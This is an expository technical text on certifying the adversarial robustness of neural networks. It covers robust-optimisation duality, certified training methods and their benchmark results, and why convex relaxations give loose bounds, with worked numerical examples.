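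## How does this relate to robust optimisation?

Robust optimisation is the study of decisions that must stay feasible when some of the data are uncertain. Its standard technique replaces a worst case over all possible data with a search for multipliers, the same step that produces a dual certificate for a network. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski set out the theory in their textbook *Robust Optimization* (2009), and Wong and Kolter describe their method as an extension of it to deep networks. The connection also gives a way to train a network so that good certificates for it exist.

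### One uncertain constraint

Suppose a factory has 100 kg of a material and makes $w_1$ units of one product and $w_2$ of another. A unit of the first product needs $a_1$ kg, estimated at 2, and a unit of the second needs $a_2$ kg, estimated at 3, but each estimate could be off by up to 0.1 kg. Making 20 of each uses 100 kg if the estimates are right, but 104 kg if both are 0.1 kg too low. A robust plan must satisfy $a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 \le 100$ for every possible $a_1$ and $a_2$, which is infinitely many constraints.

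In general, let $w$ be the decision, and let the uncertain coefficients $a$ range over a nonempty set described by linear inequalities, $Ga \le g$. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
& a^\top w \le \beta \;\text{ for all } a \text{ with } Ga \le g \\
\Longleftrightarrow \quad & \max_a \{\, w^\top a : Ga \le g \,\} \le \beta \\
\Longleftrightarrow \quad & \min_y \{\, g^\top y : y \ge 0,\; G^\top y = w \,\} \le \beta \\
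\Longleftrightarrow \quad & \text{there is a } y \ge 0 \text{ with } G^\top y = w \text{ and } g^\top y \le \beta.
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line is the robust counterpart of the constraint. Any such $y$ proves the constraint for all $a$ by weak duality, and such a $y$ exists whenever the constraint holds for all $a$ by strong duality. In the factory example, weights of 20 on both $a_1 \le 2.1$ and $a_2 \le 3.1$ give the worst case of 104.

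The counterpart is linear in $w$ and $y$ together, so the planner doesn't need to know $y$ in advance and can find both by solving one ordinary linear program.

### Boxes and budgets

If each coefficient can differ from its estimate $\hat{a}_j$ by at most $\varepsilon$, the counterpart simplifies to

$$\hat{a}^\top w + \varepsilon \|w\|_1 \le \beta.$$

In the worst case, coefficient $j$ adds $\varepsilon |w_j|$.

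Guarding against every coefficient being wrong at once can worsen the objective value substantially. Bertsimas and Sim, in *The Price of Robustness* (2004), let the planner choose a budget $\Gamma$ and assume that at most $\Gamma$ coefficients differ from their estimates. For a whole number $\Gamma$, the penalty is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the $\Gamma$ largest values of $|w_j|$. With $w = (3, -2, 1)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.6 for the full box and 0.3 for a budget of one.

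Writing a separate constraint for each choice of coefficients would be hopeless, since there are more than $10^{22}$ ways to choose 10 out of 784. Duality replaces them all with $n + 1$ multipliers, $\rho \ge 0$ and $p_j \ge 0$:

$$\hat{a}^\top w + \Gamma \rho + \sum_j p_j \le \beta, \qquad \rho + p_j \ge \varepsilon |w_j| \;\text{ for every } j.$$

This is the same penalty that Dvijotham and colleagues' dual gives for an attacker who may change only $m$ pixels. Bertsimas and Sim also proved that if $n$ coefficients vary independently and symmetrically, the chance of violating the constraint is at most $e^{-\Gamma^2/2n}$. With 100 coefficients and a budget of $\Gamma = 30$, this bound is about 1%. The guarantee doesn't help against an attacker, because an attacker chooses all the pixels together and they no longer vary independently.

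### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier with two classes predicts the sign of $w^\top x + b$. If the correct label is $t = \pm 1$, the margin $m = t(w^\top x + b)$ is positive when the prediction is right. The smallest margin over the box around $\hat{x}$ is exactly

$$t(w^\top \hat{x} + b) - \varepsilon \|w\|_1 .$$

This explains why many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Handwritten digit images typically have 784 pixels. If the weights average 0.05 in size, changing each pixel by 0.1 can change the score by about 0.005 per pixel, or 3.92 in total. According to Wong and Kolter, one of the original papers on adversarial examples noted that a 1-norm penalty inside the loss makes a linear model robust, a fact well known in robust optimisation.

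Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved a related result for support vector machines in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2009). A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained to minimise the total hinge loss $\sum_i \max(0, 1 - m_i)$ plus a penalty on the size of the weights. In the theorem, an adversary may shift the training examples by $\delta_1, \delta_2, \dots$ with a shared budget $\sum_i \|\delta_i\|_\infty \le c$. If no linear classifier gets every training example right, then minimising the worst-case hinge loss is equivalent to minimising the ordinary hinge loss plus $c\|w\|_1$. The penalty is usually justified as a way to prevent overfitting, but this result shows that it also protects against shifts in the training data.

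The proof is short. A shift $\delta_i$ lowers the margin of example $i$ by at most $\|\delta_i\|_\infty \|w\|_1$, so the total loss rises by at most $c\|w\|_1$. For any weights, some example has a margin of zero or less, and using the whole budget on that example raises the loss by exactly $c\|w\|_1$. Other norms work the same way, and the Euclidean penalty of the usual support vector machine corresponds to a Euclidean budget.

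If every example instead has its own box of size $\varepsilon$, as in network verification, the penalty moves inside each loss term, which becomes $\max(0, 1 - m_i + \varepsilon\|w\|_1)$. An example with a margin of 5 adds to the loss only when $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ exceeds 4.

### What carries over to a network

The term $\varepsilon\|\hat{\nu}^{(0)}\|_1$ in the dual network's bound is the robust counterpart for a box, with $\hat{\nu}^{(0)}$ in place of $w$. If the network has no hidden layers, $\hat{\nu}^{(0)}$ is the difference between two rows of weights, and the bound is exact.

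With hidden layers, the dual condition is still sufficient but no longer necessary, because the inner problem is non-convex and linear duality applies only to its relaxation. This is why the true bound $f \le 2.5$ for the small network has no certificate.

Training also lacks the convexity that makes the factory's problem easy. In the factory's problem, the constraints are linear, and the decision and the multipliers appear in separate terms. A network's weights multiply the dual variables in $\hat{\nu}^{(i)} = (W^{(i+1)})^\top \nu^{(i+1)}$ and also determine the pre-activation bounds. Choosing the weights and multipliers together is therefore a non-convex problem, and gradient descent may stop at a poor solution, although the certificates it finds along the way are still valid.

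### Training on the bound

Robust training looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss $L$ low at the worst input near each training example:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \max_{x \in S_n} L\big(f_\theta(x), t_n\big).$$

The dual gives an upper bound on the inner maximum. For each wrong class $j$, compute a dual bound $u_j$ on how far its score can exceed that of the correct class $t$, and set $u_t = 0$. Wong and Kolter prove that the worst-case loss is at most $L(u, t)$ if adding the same number to every score leaves the loss unchanged and raising a wrong class's score never lowers it. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, satisfies both conditions because it equals $\log\big(1 + \sum_{j \ne t} e^{f_j - f_t}\big)$. Subtracting the correct class's score from every score leaves the loss unchanged, and replacing each difference with its upper bound cannot lower it. This replacement adds some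 looseness, since the differences may not all reach their maximum at the same input.

Each $u_j$ is itself a minimum over multipliers, here the slopes $\alpha$, so the training problem becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \min_\alpha \; \sum_n L\big(u(\theta, \alpha), t_n\big).$$

Weak duality turns the min-max problem into a joint minimisation over weights and multipliers. Stopping the search over multipliers early only overestimates the worst-case loss, so a low value guarantees that this loss is low, whereas stopping a search over inputs early underestimates it. Wong and Kolter keep their fixed rule $\alpha = k$ and train only the weights, with gradients that also pass through the calculation of $l$ and $u$. The learned verifiers in the last section train the weights and a predictor of the multipliers together.

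To see joint minimisation at work, let the small network have one adjustable weight $\theta$ between 0 and 1:

$$s_1 = x_1 + \theta x_2, \quad s_2 = x_1 - \theta x_2, \quad f = z_1 + z_2.$$

The original network has $\theta = 1$. The true maximum is 2 for every $\theta$ in this range, reached at $(1, 0)$. The pre-activation bounds are $\pm(1 + \theta)$, and the same calculations as before give these bounds:

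| $\theta$ | True maximum | Dual bound, $2 + \theta$ | Interval bound, $2 + 2\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| ½ | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If we put the free multiplier $\mu$ from the last section on both equations for $s$, the bound is $2 + 2\theta(1 - \mu)$ for $\mu$ between 0 and ½. We start from $\theta = 1$ and $\mu = 0$, where the bound is 4. One gradient step of size 0.1 moves $\theta$ to 0.8 and $\mu$ to 0.2, and the bound falls to 3.28. A second step moves $\theta$ to 0.64 and $\mu$ to 0.36, and the bound falls to about 2.82. No choice of multipliers can bring the bound below 3 for the original network, so the extra improvement comes from changing the network into one that is easier to verify.

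At $\theta = 0$ the bound is exact, but the network ignores $x_2$. If $x_2$ carried information about the correct answer, the network would make more mistakes on unaltered inputs.

### Adversarial training minimises a lower bound

Adversarial training, in the form that Madry and colleagues made standard in 2017, approaches the same min-max problem from the other side. For each training example, it runs an attack such as projected gradient descent and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the input $x_{\text{adv}}$ that the attack found. This gives the opposite kind of bound:

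$$L\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{adv}}), t\big) \;\le\; \max_{x \in S} L\big(f_\theta(x), t\big) \;\le\; L(u, t).$$

In the example, an attack finds the input $(1, 0)$, where $f = 2$ for every value of $\theta$. Adversarial training on this input therefore does not change $\theta$, and the network stays as hard to verify as before.

The same happens in real networks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compares an adversarially trained network with one trained for certification on CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour photographs, with $\varepsilon = 2/255$. The adversarially trained network classified 88.23% of unaltered test images correctly, and 73.26% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, but a strong verifier could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 images. The network trained for certification was less accurate, at 81.55% on unaltered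 images and 70.71% under attack, but the verifier certified 64.4% of the same 500.

The adversarially trained network may be robust on most of the images that resisted attack, but the verifier could neither prove nor refute this in the time available.

### The first certified networks

Wong and Kolter trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, using their bound as the loss, and repeated the experiment on three other data sets. The certified error in the table is the share of test images for which they could not certify the correct label, so no attack within $\varepsilon$ can cause a higher error rate.

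| Data set | $\varepsilon$ | Training | Clean error | Error under attack | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | standard | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| | | robust | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Clothing images | 0.1 | standard | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| | | robust | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Human activity sensors | 0.05 | standard | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| | | robust | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
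| House numbers | 0.01 | standard | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| | | robust | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

(For house numbers, the paper's text gives slightly higher figures for the robust network, 34.52% under attack and 42.09% certified.)

The true worst-case error of the robust digit classifier lies between 4.11% and 5.82%. The bound is useless for the standard classifier. Robust training raised the clean error on digits by less than one percentage point, but more than doubled it on clothing images. It also took 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as usual, because the exact bound needs many passes.

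Wong, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, reduced this computation by estimating the 1-norm. They draw random numbers $r_j$ from the standard Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. The sum $\sum_j \nu_j r_j$ then has the same distribution as a single standard Cauchy number multiplied by $\|\nu\|_1$. Since the median absolute value of a standard Cauchy number is 1, the median of $\big|\sum_j \nu_j r_j\big|$ over several draws estimates the norm. The number of passes no longer grows with the size of the network, and ten draws were enough to train a digit classifier about as good as one trained on the exact bound. The estimate doesn't prove robustness, but the exact bound is practical to compute at test time, when there are no gradients to store.

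The paper also extended the dual to networks with skip connections, which let a layer's output bypass some later layers. With these changes, the best single network reached a certified error of 3.67% on digits at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and 46.11% on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 2/255$, where the previous best was 80%.

The paper's headline results are lower, at 3.1% and 36.4%. They come from cascades, which are sequences of networks where each one handles only the inputs that the earlier ones could not certify. With cascades, the clean error rose from 1.08% to 3.13% on digits and from 31.72% to 35.93% on CIFAR-10.

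Each certificate in the cascade covers one network's answer, but not the choice of which network answers. Suppose the input is a single number and $\varepsilon = 1$. The first network answers A below zero and B above it, and the second always answers B. At $x = -0.5$, the input is too close to zero for the first network to certify its answer, so the second takes over and certifies B. An attacker can now move the input to $-1.5$, where the first network certifies A. The cascade then answers A, even though the second network's certificate was correct. The cascade figures are therefore not proved limits on the error under attack, while the single-network figures are.

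### Why looser bounds often train better networks

In early experiments with learned verifiers, tighter bounds improved the trained networks only slightly, even though such bounds are closer to the worst-case loss that training is supposed to minimise. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks*, report that learned multipliers reduced the certified error on house numbers from 45.92%, with interval bounds, to 41.52%. The gains on digits and CIFAR-10 were smaller. They called the difference "surprisingly small" and left open whether training needs tighter bounds.

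*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) trained the same digit network with several relaxations at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. It measured each relaxation's tightness on a normally trained network, by plotting the share of images the relaxation could certify at each $\varepsilon$ and taking the area under the curve.

| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
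|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Intervals for unstable neurons only | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| Intervals for hidden layers, CROWN for the output | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter's relaxation | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The loosest relaxation gave the best network, and the cause must be the optimisation rather than the tighter bounds themselves. If one relaxation is always tighter than another, then on any network it certifies every example that the looser one does, including on the best network that the looser one can produce. A perfect optimiser would therefore do at least as well with the tighter relaxation. Using intervals only for unstable neurons is always tighter than using them everywhere, but it gave a worse result.

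Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties that make it harder. Some relaxations are discontinuous, so a tiny change in a weight can make the bound jump. CROWN is discontinuous because its slope rule switches between 0 and 1. In the original small network, add a bias $b$ to both neurons, so that their bounds are $-2 + b$ and $2 + b$. If $b$ is slightly below zero, CROWN uses a slope of 0 and proves $f \ge 0$. At $b = 0$, it uses a slope of 1 and proves only $f \ge -2$, a jump that the gradient just below zero does not reflect.

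The other property is sensitivity, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights change. Wong and Kolter's relaxation is continuous, but both $u$ and $l$ in its slope $u/(u-l)$ depend on the weights, and the slopes of successive layers are multiplied together. An interval bound is much simpler because it is piecewise linear in any one weight when the others are fixed.

Interval training also changes the network so that interval bounds become accurate. In the example with $\theta$, the interval bound falls twice as fast as the dual bound when $\theta$ shrinks, and both are exact at $\theta = 0$. Training with the interval bound therefore pushes the network harder towards being easy to verify, which also limits what it can do. Wong, Schmidt and colleagues saw a similar effect with their own bound, where the penalty drove many weights to exactly zero.

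Researchers have tried to make tight relaxations usable in training. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) smooths the loss to remove its jumps and local minima. But the strongest recent results use a different method.

### Combining attacks with intervals

Most leading methods now mix the two kinds of training. The method called MTL-IBP, for example, minimises

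$$(1 - \kappa)\, L_{\text{attack}} + \kappa\, L_{\text{interval}},$$

where $\kappa$ is between 0 and 1. SABR, another such method, calculates interval bounds for a small box around an attack's result instead of the full box. Neither loss is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst case. This does no harm, because the proof comes later, when a verifier such as α,β-CROWN examines the finished network. Dual bounds have thus largely moved out of training and into the final verification, where their tightness is useful and nobody has to differentiate them with respect to the network's weights.

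Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network that the certified network learns to imitate. De Palma's version matches the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, match the teacher's predicted probabilities and keep the interval loss separate. In their experiments, lowering $\kappa$ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raised clean accuracy throughout. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but collapsed once the network became too hard to verify.

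In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched for better training settings for older methods. They argue that we learn little about a method from a single result, since each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so they compare whole trade-off curves. On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 2/255$, for example, one SABR network has 64.44% certified and 80.15% clean accuracy. Another has 0.33 points less certified accuracy and 1.81 points more clean accuracy.

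The table gives certified accuracy first and clean accuracy second. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of slightly larger photographs. The results for 2025 come from CTBench, a benchmark that retrained earlier methods under common conditions.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only (2025) | 55.99 / 67.49 | 35.28 / 48.51 | 19.82 / 26.77 |
| MTL-IBP (2025) | 64.41 / 78.82 | 35.41 / 54.28 | 27.73 / 35.97 |
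| De Palma (2026) | 64.43 / 81.59 | 35.05 / 55.18 | 27.61 / 43.86 |
| Melis and colleagues (2026) | 65.08 / 79.21 | 35.84 / 53.69 | 28.19 / 40.06 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned by Kaulen and colleagues (2026) | 64.54 / 79.87 | 35.27 / 54.18 | 30.67 / 39.75 |

On handwritten digits at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Melis and colleagues reach 98.53% certified and 99.25% clean accuracy. Their certified error of 1.47% is about a quarter of Wong and Kolter's, and their clean error is also lower. On photographs, certified training still greatly reduces clean accuracy. Their certified network lost 6.72 points of clean accuracy relative to its adversarially trained teacher on TinyImageNet, 9.46 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 19.86 at 8/255. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma reached 14.12% certified and 28.62% clean accuracy at $\varepsilon = 1/255$.

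Many of the differences between methods are too small to be meaningful. When Kaulen and colleagues trained each method three times, the results had a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points, and they disregard smaller differences. By this standard, the gains on CIFAR-10 since 2025 are mostly in clean accuracy, and the clearest gain in certified accuracy is on TinyImageNet. The figures are probably also somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their training settings using the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate images for this on CIFAR-10, the results were almost always worse.

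At 8/255, progress has nearly stopped. Plain interval training, when retuned, reaches 35.35% certified accuracy, within half a point of the best result in the table. SortNet, an older design without ReLUs whose layers cannot amplify changes to the input, has the best certified accuracy at this radius, 40.39%. Its clean accuracy is 54.84%, and it falls well behind on the other two benchmarks.

At this radius, better certificates alone could raise certified accuracy by at most 0.85 points. Melis and colleagues' network classifies 36.69% of the images correctly under AutoAttack, which is the most any verifier could certify, and 35.84% already have a proof. At 2/255, better certificates could add up to 3.3 points. The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is far wider for the paper's adversarially trained teachers, because the verifier certified none of the first ten images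 within 1,000 seconds each.

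## How loose is the bound, and what tightens it?

A dual bound is always valid, but it can lie so far above the true worst case that it proves nothing useful. The adversarially trained networks in the last section resisted attacks on most images, yet a strong verifier could certify very few of those images. The slack comes from the relaxation, from loose pre-activation bounds and from suboptimal multipliers. Solving the dual exactly removes only the slack caused by the multipliers.

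### Three sources of slack

Write $p_{\mathrm{LP}}(l, u)$ for the optimum of the linear program that uses the pre-activation bounds $l$ and $u$, and let $l^\circ$ and $u^\circ$ be the true smallest and largest values of each neuron's input. For every dual feasible $y$,

$$p^\star \;\le\; p_{\mathrm{LP}}(l^\circ, u^\circ) \;\le\; p_{\mathrm{LP}}(l, u) \;\le\; y^\top b.$$

From left to right, the gaps come from the triangles, the pre-activation bounds and the multipliers.

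In the small network, the true range of both neurons is $[-2, 2]$. If a verifier uses the valid but loose range $[-3, 3]$, the long side of each triangle becomes $z_k \le \tfrac12 s_k + \tfrac32$, and the best bound is $f \le x_1 + 3 \le 4$. If the verifier also puts an unnecessary weight of ½ on each of $x_2 \le 1$ and $-x_2 \le 1$, the bound rises to 5.

| | Bound on $f$ | Source of the extra slack |
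|---|---|---|
| True maximum | 2 | |
| True ranges, best multipliers | 3 | triangles |
| Ranges of $[-3, 3]$, best multipliers | 4 | pre-activation bounds |
| Ranges of $[-3, 3]$, wasteful multipliers | 5 | multipliers |

Solving the dual reduces the 5 to 4, and better ranges reduce the 4 to 3. Going below 3 requires a different relaxation.

In a deep network, the three sources of slack reinforce each other. Slack in an early layer widens the computed ranges of later neurons, which makes their triangles larger and adds more slack, and this continues layer by layer to the output.

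### The square and the diamond

Each of $s_1$ and $s_2$ ranges over $[-2, 2]$, but together they do not fill the square $[-2, 2]^2$. Since

$$|s_1| + |s_2| = 2\max(|x_1|, |x_2|) \le 2,$$

they fill only a diamond with half the square's area.

The two triangles together describe the convex hull of the ReLU layer's graph over the whole square. The layer equations restrict $(s_1, s_2)$ to the diamond, but the triangles still allow averages of graph points that lie outside it. The linear program's optimum has $s = (1, 1)$, which is in the diamond, and $z = (1.5, 1.5)$. This point is an average of true ReLU outputs at three corners of the square, all outside the diamond, with weight ½ on $s = (2, 2)$ and ¼ each on $(2, -2)$ and $(-2, 2)$.

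The constraint $z_1 + z_2 \le 2$ excludes this point. It holds for the real network, as the four on/off cases in the first section showed. Once it is added to the linear program, the certificate that gives it multiplier 1 and every other constraint multiplier 0 proves the exact bound $f \le 2$.

In this example, the added constraint is already the bound we want, so the certificate adds nothing to what we proved by checking the four cases. In a larger network, a joint constraint would cover a few neurons in the middle, and we would use the other multipliers to derive a bound on the output from it.

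No weighted sum of the original constraints can produce $z_1 + z_2 \le 2$, since the linear program's maximum is 3. Any constraint that tightens the relaxation therefore needs a proof from outside the linear program, and a complete certificate must include that proof.

### Solving the relaxation exactly

Salman and colleagues measured how much the bound could improve with better multipliers and pre-activation bounds. They compared three versions. The first, greedy version uses Wong and Kolter's backward pass throughout. The second keeps the greedy pre-activation bounds but solves the final linear program exactly. The third also solves linear programs for the bounds of every hidden neuron, which gives the best bound possible with triangles alone. For a network with 10,000 neurons, the third version needs roughly 10,000 linear programs per image. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 nodes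 and took more than 22 years of processor time.

One experiment searched for the largest $\varepsilon$ that each version could certify and the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which projected gradient descent found a violation. The table gives averages over ten handwritten digits for a small convolutional network.

| Training | Greedy | Final program exact | All programs exact | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
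| Standard | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.053 |
| Adversarial | 0.073 | 0.077 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.153 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.227 |

Moving from the first column to the second removes the slack caused by the final multipliers, and moving to the third removes the slack in the pre-activation bounds that better multipliers can remove. The remaining 85% to 90% of the gap in each row comes either from the triangles or from attacks that missed a smaller violation. The smallest gains in the table are uncertain because the search for $\varepsilon$ had a tolerance of 5% of the greedy value.

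A second experiment ran an exact integer-programming solver, with a limit of one hour, to separate the slack caused by the triangles from the gap caused by weak attacks. The networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons. For the network adversarially trained at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the greedy bound showed that the error under attack was at most 71.34%, and solving every linear program lowered this bound to 61.59%. The exact solver did not finish, but it proved that the error was at most 34.37%, so the triangles account for at least 27 percentage points of the slack in the linear-programming bound.

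For networks trained on Wong and Kolter's bound, the main source of slack varied. The exact solver finished, so the true error is known. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it was 14.45%, compared with 18.32% for the greedy bound and 17.24% with every program solved, so most of the slack came from the triangles. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$ the true error was 59.85%, and solving every program removed 6.68 of the greedy bound's 7.00 points of slack. But that network also misclassified 39.22% of unaltered images, probably too many for practical use.

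Salman and colleagues found a limit on how tight the bounds can be and called it the convex relaxation barrier. Their results support the name for networks with standard or adversarial training, where the bounds stayed very loose even with a perfect solver.

### Can any convex relaxation be exact?

Two networks can compute the same function and still get different bounds, but rewriting a network cannot always avoid the barrier. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) studies which functions have at least one network that a given relaxation bounds exactly. Under the triangle relaxation, every convex piecewise linear function of one variable has such a network, but even the two-variable function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ does not.

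Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, work through this case. For inputs in $[0, 1]$, write

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + z, \qquad z = \max(0, x_1 - x_2).$$

The triangle gives $z \le \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2) + \tfrac12$, so the output is at most $\tfrac12(x_1 + x_2) + \tfrac12 \le 1.5$. The inequality $z \le 1 - x_2$ also holds, because both $0$ and $x_1 - x_2$ are at most $1 - x_2$. Adding $x_2$ to both sides gives an output of at most 1, which is exact. The triangle cannot include this inequality because it relates $z$ only to $s$, not to $x_2$ separately.

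Relaxations that involve several neurons at once, called multi-neuron relaxations, are thus strictly more powerful. But Mao and colleagues prove that they are not always exact either, however much computation they use. They consider the tightest relaxation that treats one layer at a time, which takes the convex hull of each layer's whole graph. In their example, two hidden neurons can output $(2, 0)$ or $(0, 2)$ but never $(1, 1)$, and the rest of the network computes

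$$|z_1 - 1| + |z_2 - 1|.$$

The true output is never below 1, but the convex hull of the possible values of $z$ contains the midpoint $(1, 1)$, where the output would be 0. Constraints on later layers cannot exclude this midpoint, because they do not involve the inputs that produced $z$. The relaxation therefore cannot prove any lower bound above 0. Scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large.

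The problem remains even when a method relaxes several layers together. Suppose a method takes the convex hull of any group of consecutive layers that makes up 90% of the network. If we separate the two halves of the example with enough layers that only copy their input, no such group contains both halves. The same argument works for every fixed share below 100%. At 100%, the method computes the convex hull of the whole network, which amounts to solving the original problem. Mao and colleagues call this the universal convex barrier, extend it to sigmoid and tanh, and provide computer-checked proofs in the language Lean.

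These theorems concern worst-case networks, but every continuous piecewise linear function can be computed by some network that the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. The proof adds layers that clip the output to its true range. Building them requires already knowing that range, so this is not yet a practical method.

### A neuron together with its inputs

The inequality $z \le 1 - x_2$ belongs to a family that Anderson and colleagues published in 2020. A triangle uses only the range of the neuron's input $s$, while Anderson's relaxation also uses the separate range of each value that feeds into $s$. Some papers call it a single-neuron relaxation because each inequality bounds one neuron, but the negative result about $\max(x_1, x_2)$ does not apply to it.

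It closes the gap in the small network too. Since $x_1 \le 1$,

$$z_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2) \le 1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2) \le 1 - x_2.$$

Giving both inequalities weight 1 proves $f \le 2$. This time neither inequality gives the answer by itself, but each is easy to check. The first, $z_1 \le 1 + x_2$, holds because $1 + x_2$ is at least $0$ and at least $x_1 + x_2$ on the box. The same reasoning gives $z_1 \le 1 + x_1$. Averaging the two bounds gives $z_1 \le \tfrac12 s_1 + 1$, the long side of the triangle, so the triangle's slack comes from taking this average.

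For a neuron with $n$ inputs, the family has one inequality for each of the $2^n$ sets $I$ of inputs. Let $\delta$ be 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, and let the relaxation allow anything between. If all the weights $w_j$ are positive, the inequality for $I$ is

$$z \;\le\; b\,\delta + \sum_{j \in I} w_j \big( z_j - \underline{z}_j (1 - \delta) \big) + \sum_{j \notin I} w_j \overline{z}_j \,\delta .$$

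For a negative weight, the upper and lower limits swap. The right-hand side is at least $s$ when $\delta = 1$ and at least 0 when $\delta = 0$, so the inequality holds in both states.

Each input contributes one of two terms to the inequality, depending on whether it is in $I$. Choosing the smaller term for each input therefore finds the most violated of the $2^n$ inequalities in $n$ comparisons. At the linear program's optimum for the small network, this search picks $z_1 \le 1 + x_2$ and $z_2 \le 1 - x_2$.

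Setting an inequality's dual multiplier to zero has the same effect as leaving the inequality out, so a certificate needs to list only the inequalities with nonzero multipliers. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) presents two solvers based on this principle. Active Set starts from the dual of the triangle relaxation. At each stage it finds the inequalities most violated by the current solution of the inner problem, gives them multipliers, and takes more gradient steps. Its memory use grows as it adds inequalities. Saddle Point keeps memory use proportional to the size of the network, but it limits the range of the multipliers, which can loosen the bound. On a graphics processor, both solvers produced better bounds than standard solvers in about a tenth of the time.

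De Palma and colleagues also found that the original version of Anderson's relaxation can give looser bounds than the triangle relaxation. This is because it bounds a neuron using the ranges of its inputs and omits the neuron's own pre-activation bounds, which may be much tighter. Their solvers use both the input ranges and the pre-activation bounds.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* uses inequalities of this kind in a simple propagation method, which is how it gets past the triangles' limit.

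### Adding cuts to the backward pass

In integer programming, a constraint that tightens a relaxation without removing any genuine solution is called a cutting plane, or cut. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extends the backward pass to arbitrary cuts with a method called GCP-CROWN. A cut can involve neurons from any layers and their on/off variables $\delta$.

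Take a cut without on/off variables, $h^\top s + g^\top z \le e$, and give it a multiplier $\gamma \ge 0$. The equality test for an unstable neuron $j$ becomes

$$\lambda_j - \mu_j - \tau_j = \hat{\nu}_j - \gamma g_j, \qquad \nu_j = k_j \lambda_j - \tau_j - \gamma h_j,$$

and the bound gains the term $\gamma e$. The backward pass thus subtracts $\gamma g_j$ before it picks a side of the triangle and $\gamma h_j$ afterwards, and everything else stays the same. Every $\gamma \ge 0$ and every slope in $[0, 1]$ gives a valid bound, so gradient descent can adjust them together.

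With the cut $z_1 + z_2 \le 2$ in the small network, the pass starts from $1 - \gamma$ for both neurons. For $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the original part of the bound shrinks to $3(1 - \gamma)$ and the cut adds $2\gamma$, so

$$f \le 3(1 - \gamma) + 2\gamma = 3 - \gamma.$$

The bound falls steadily from 3 to 2 as $\gamma$ rises to 1. Beyond that it gets worse again.

GCP-CROWN takes its cuts from CPLEX, a commercial integer-programming solver, with CPLEX's own case splitting turned off. CPLEX searches for cuts on CPUs while the backward passes run on a GPU, and the verifier adds each cut when it arrives. The bound is guaranteed only if the cuts are valid, so an independent checker would need a proof of each one.

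In the experiments, GCP-CROWN worked inside a verifier that also splits neurons into cases. On the oval20 benchmark, which has 100 properties for each of three image classifiers, it solved every property, taking 3 to 4 seconds per property on average. Without cuts, the same verifier averaged 118 seconds on the first classifier, but 108 of those seconds come from three properties it failed to solve, each of which the paper counts as an hour.

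The benefit is clearer on the harder oval21 benchmark. Attacks found violations for 3 of its 30 properties. GCP-CROWN verified 23 of the other 27, while the best tools in the 2021 competition verified 11. An integer-programming solver verified 15 using tight pre-activation bounds from α-CROWN but no GPU-based splitting.

### Joint constraints for a few neurons

Generating joint constraints for every group of neurons takes a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, generate them for only two or three neurons in a single layer. They choose the neurons whose uncertain state seems to widen the output range most, using a score adapted from verifiers' rules for deciding which neuron to split.

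Each joint constraint limits a sum in which every chosen neuron has coefficient −1, 0 or 1, and at least two coefficients are nonzero. There are $3^m - 2m - 1$ such patterns for $m$ neurons, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. To find the right-hand side, the method computes a dual bound on the sum for each on/off combination of the chosen neurons and keeps the largest. Each dual bound includes extra multipliers for the joint constraints already found.

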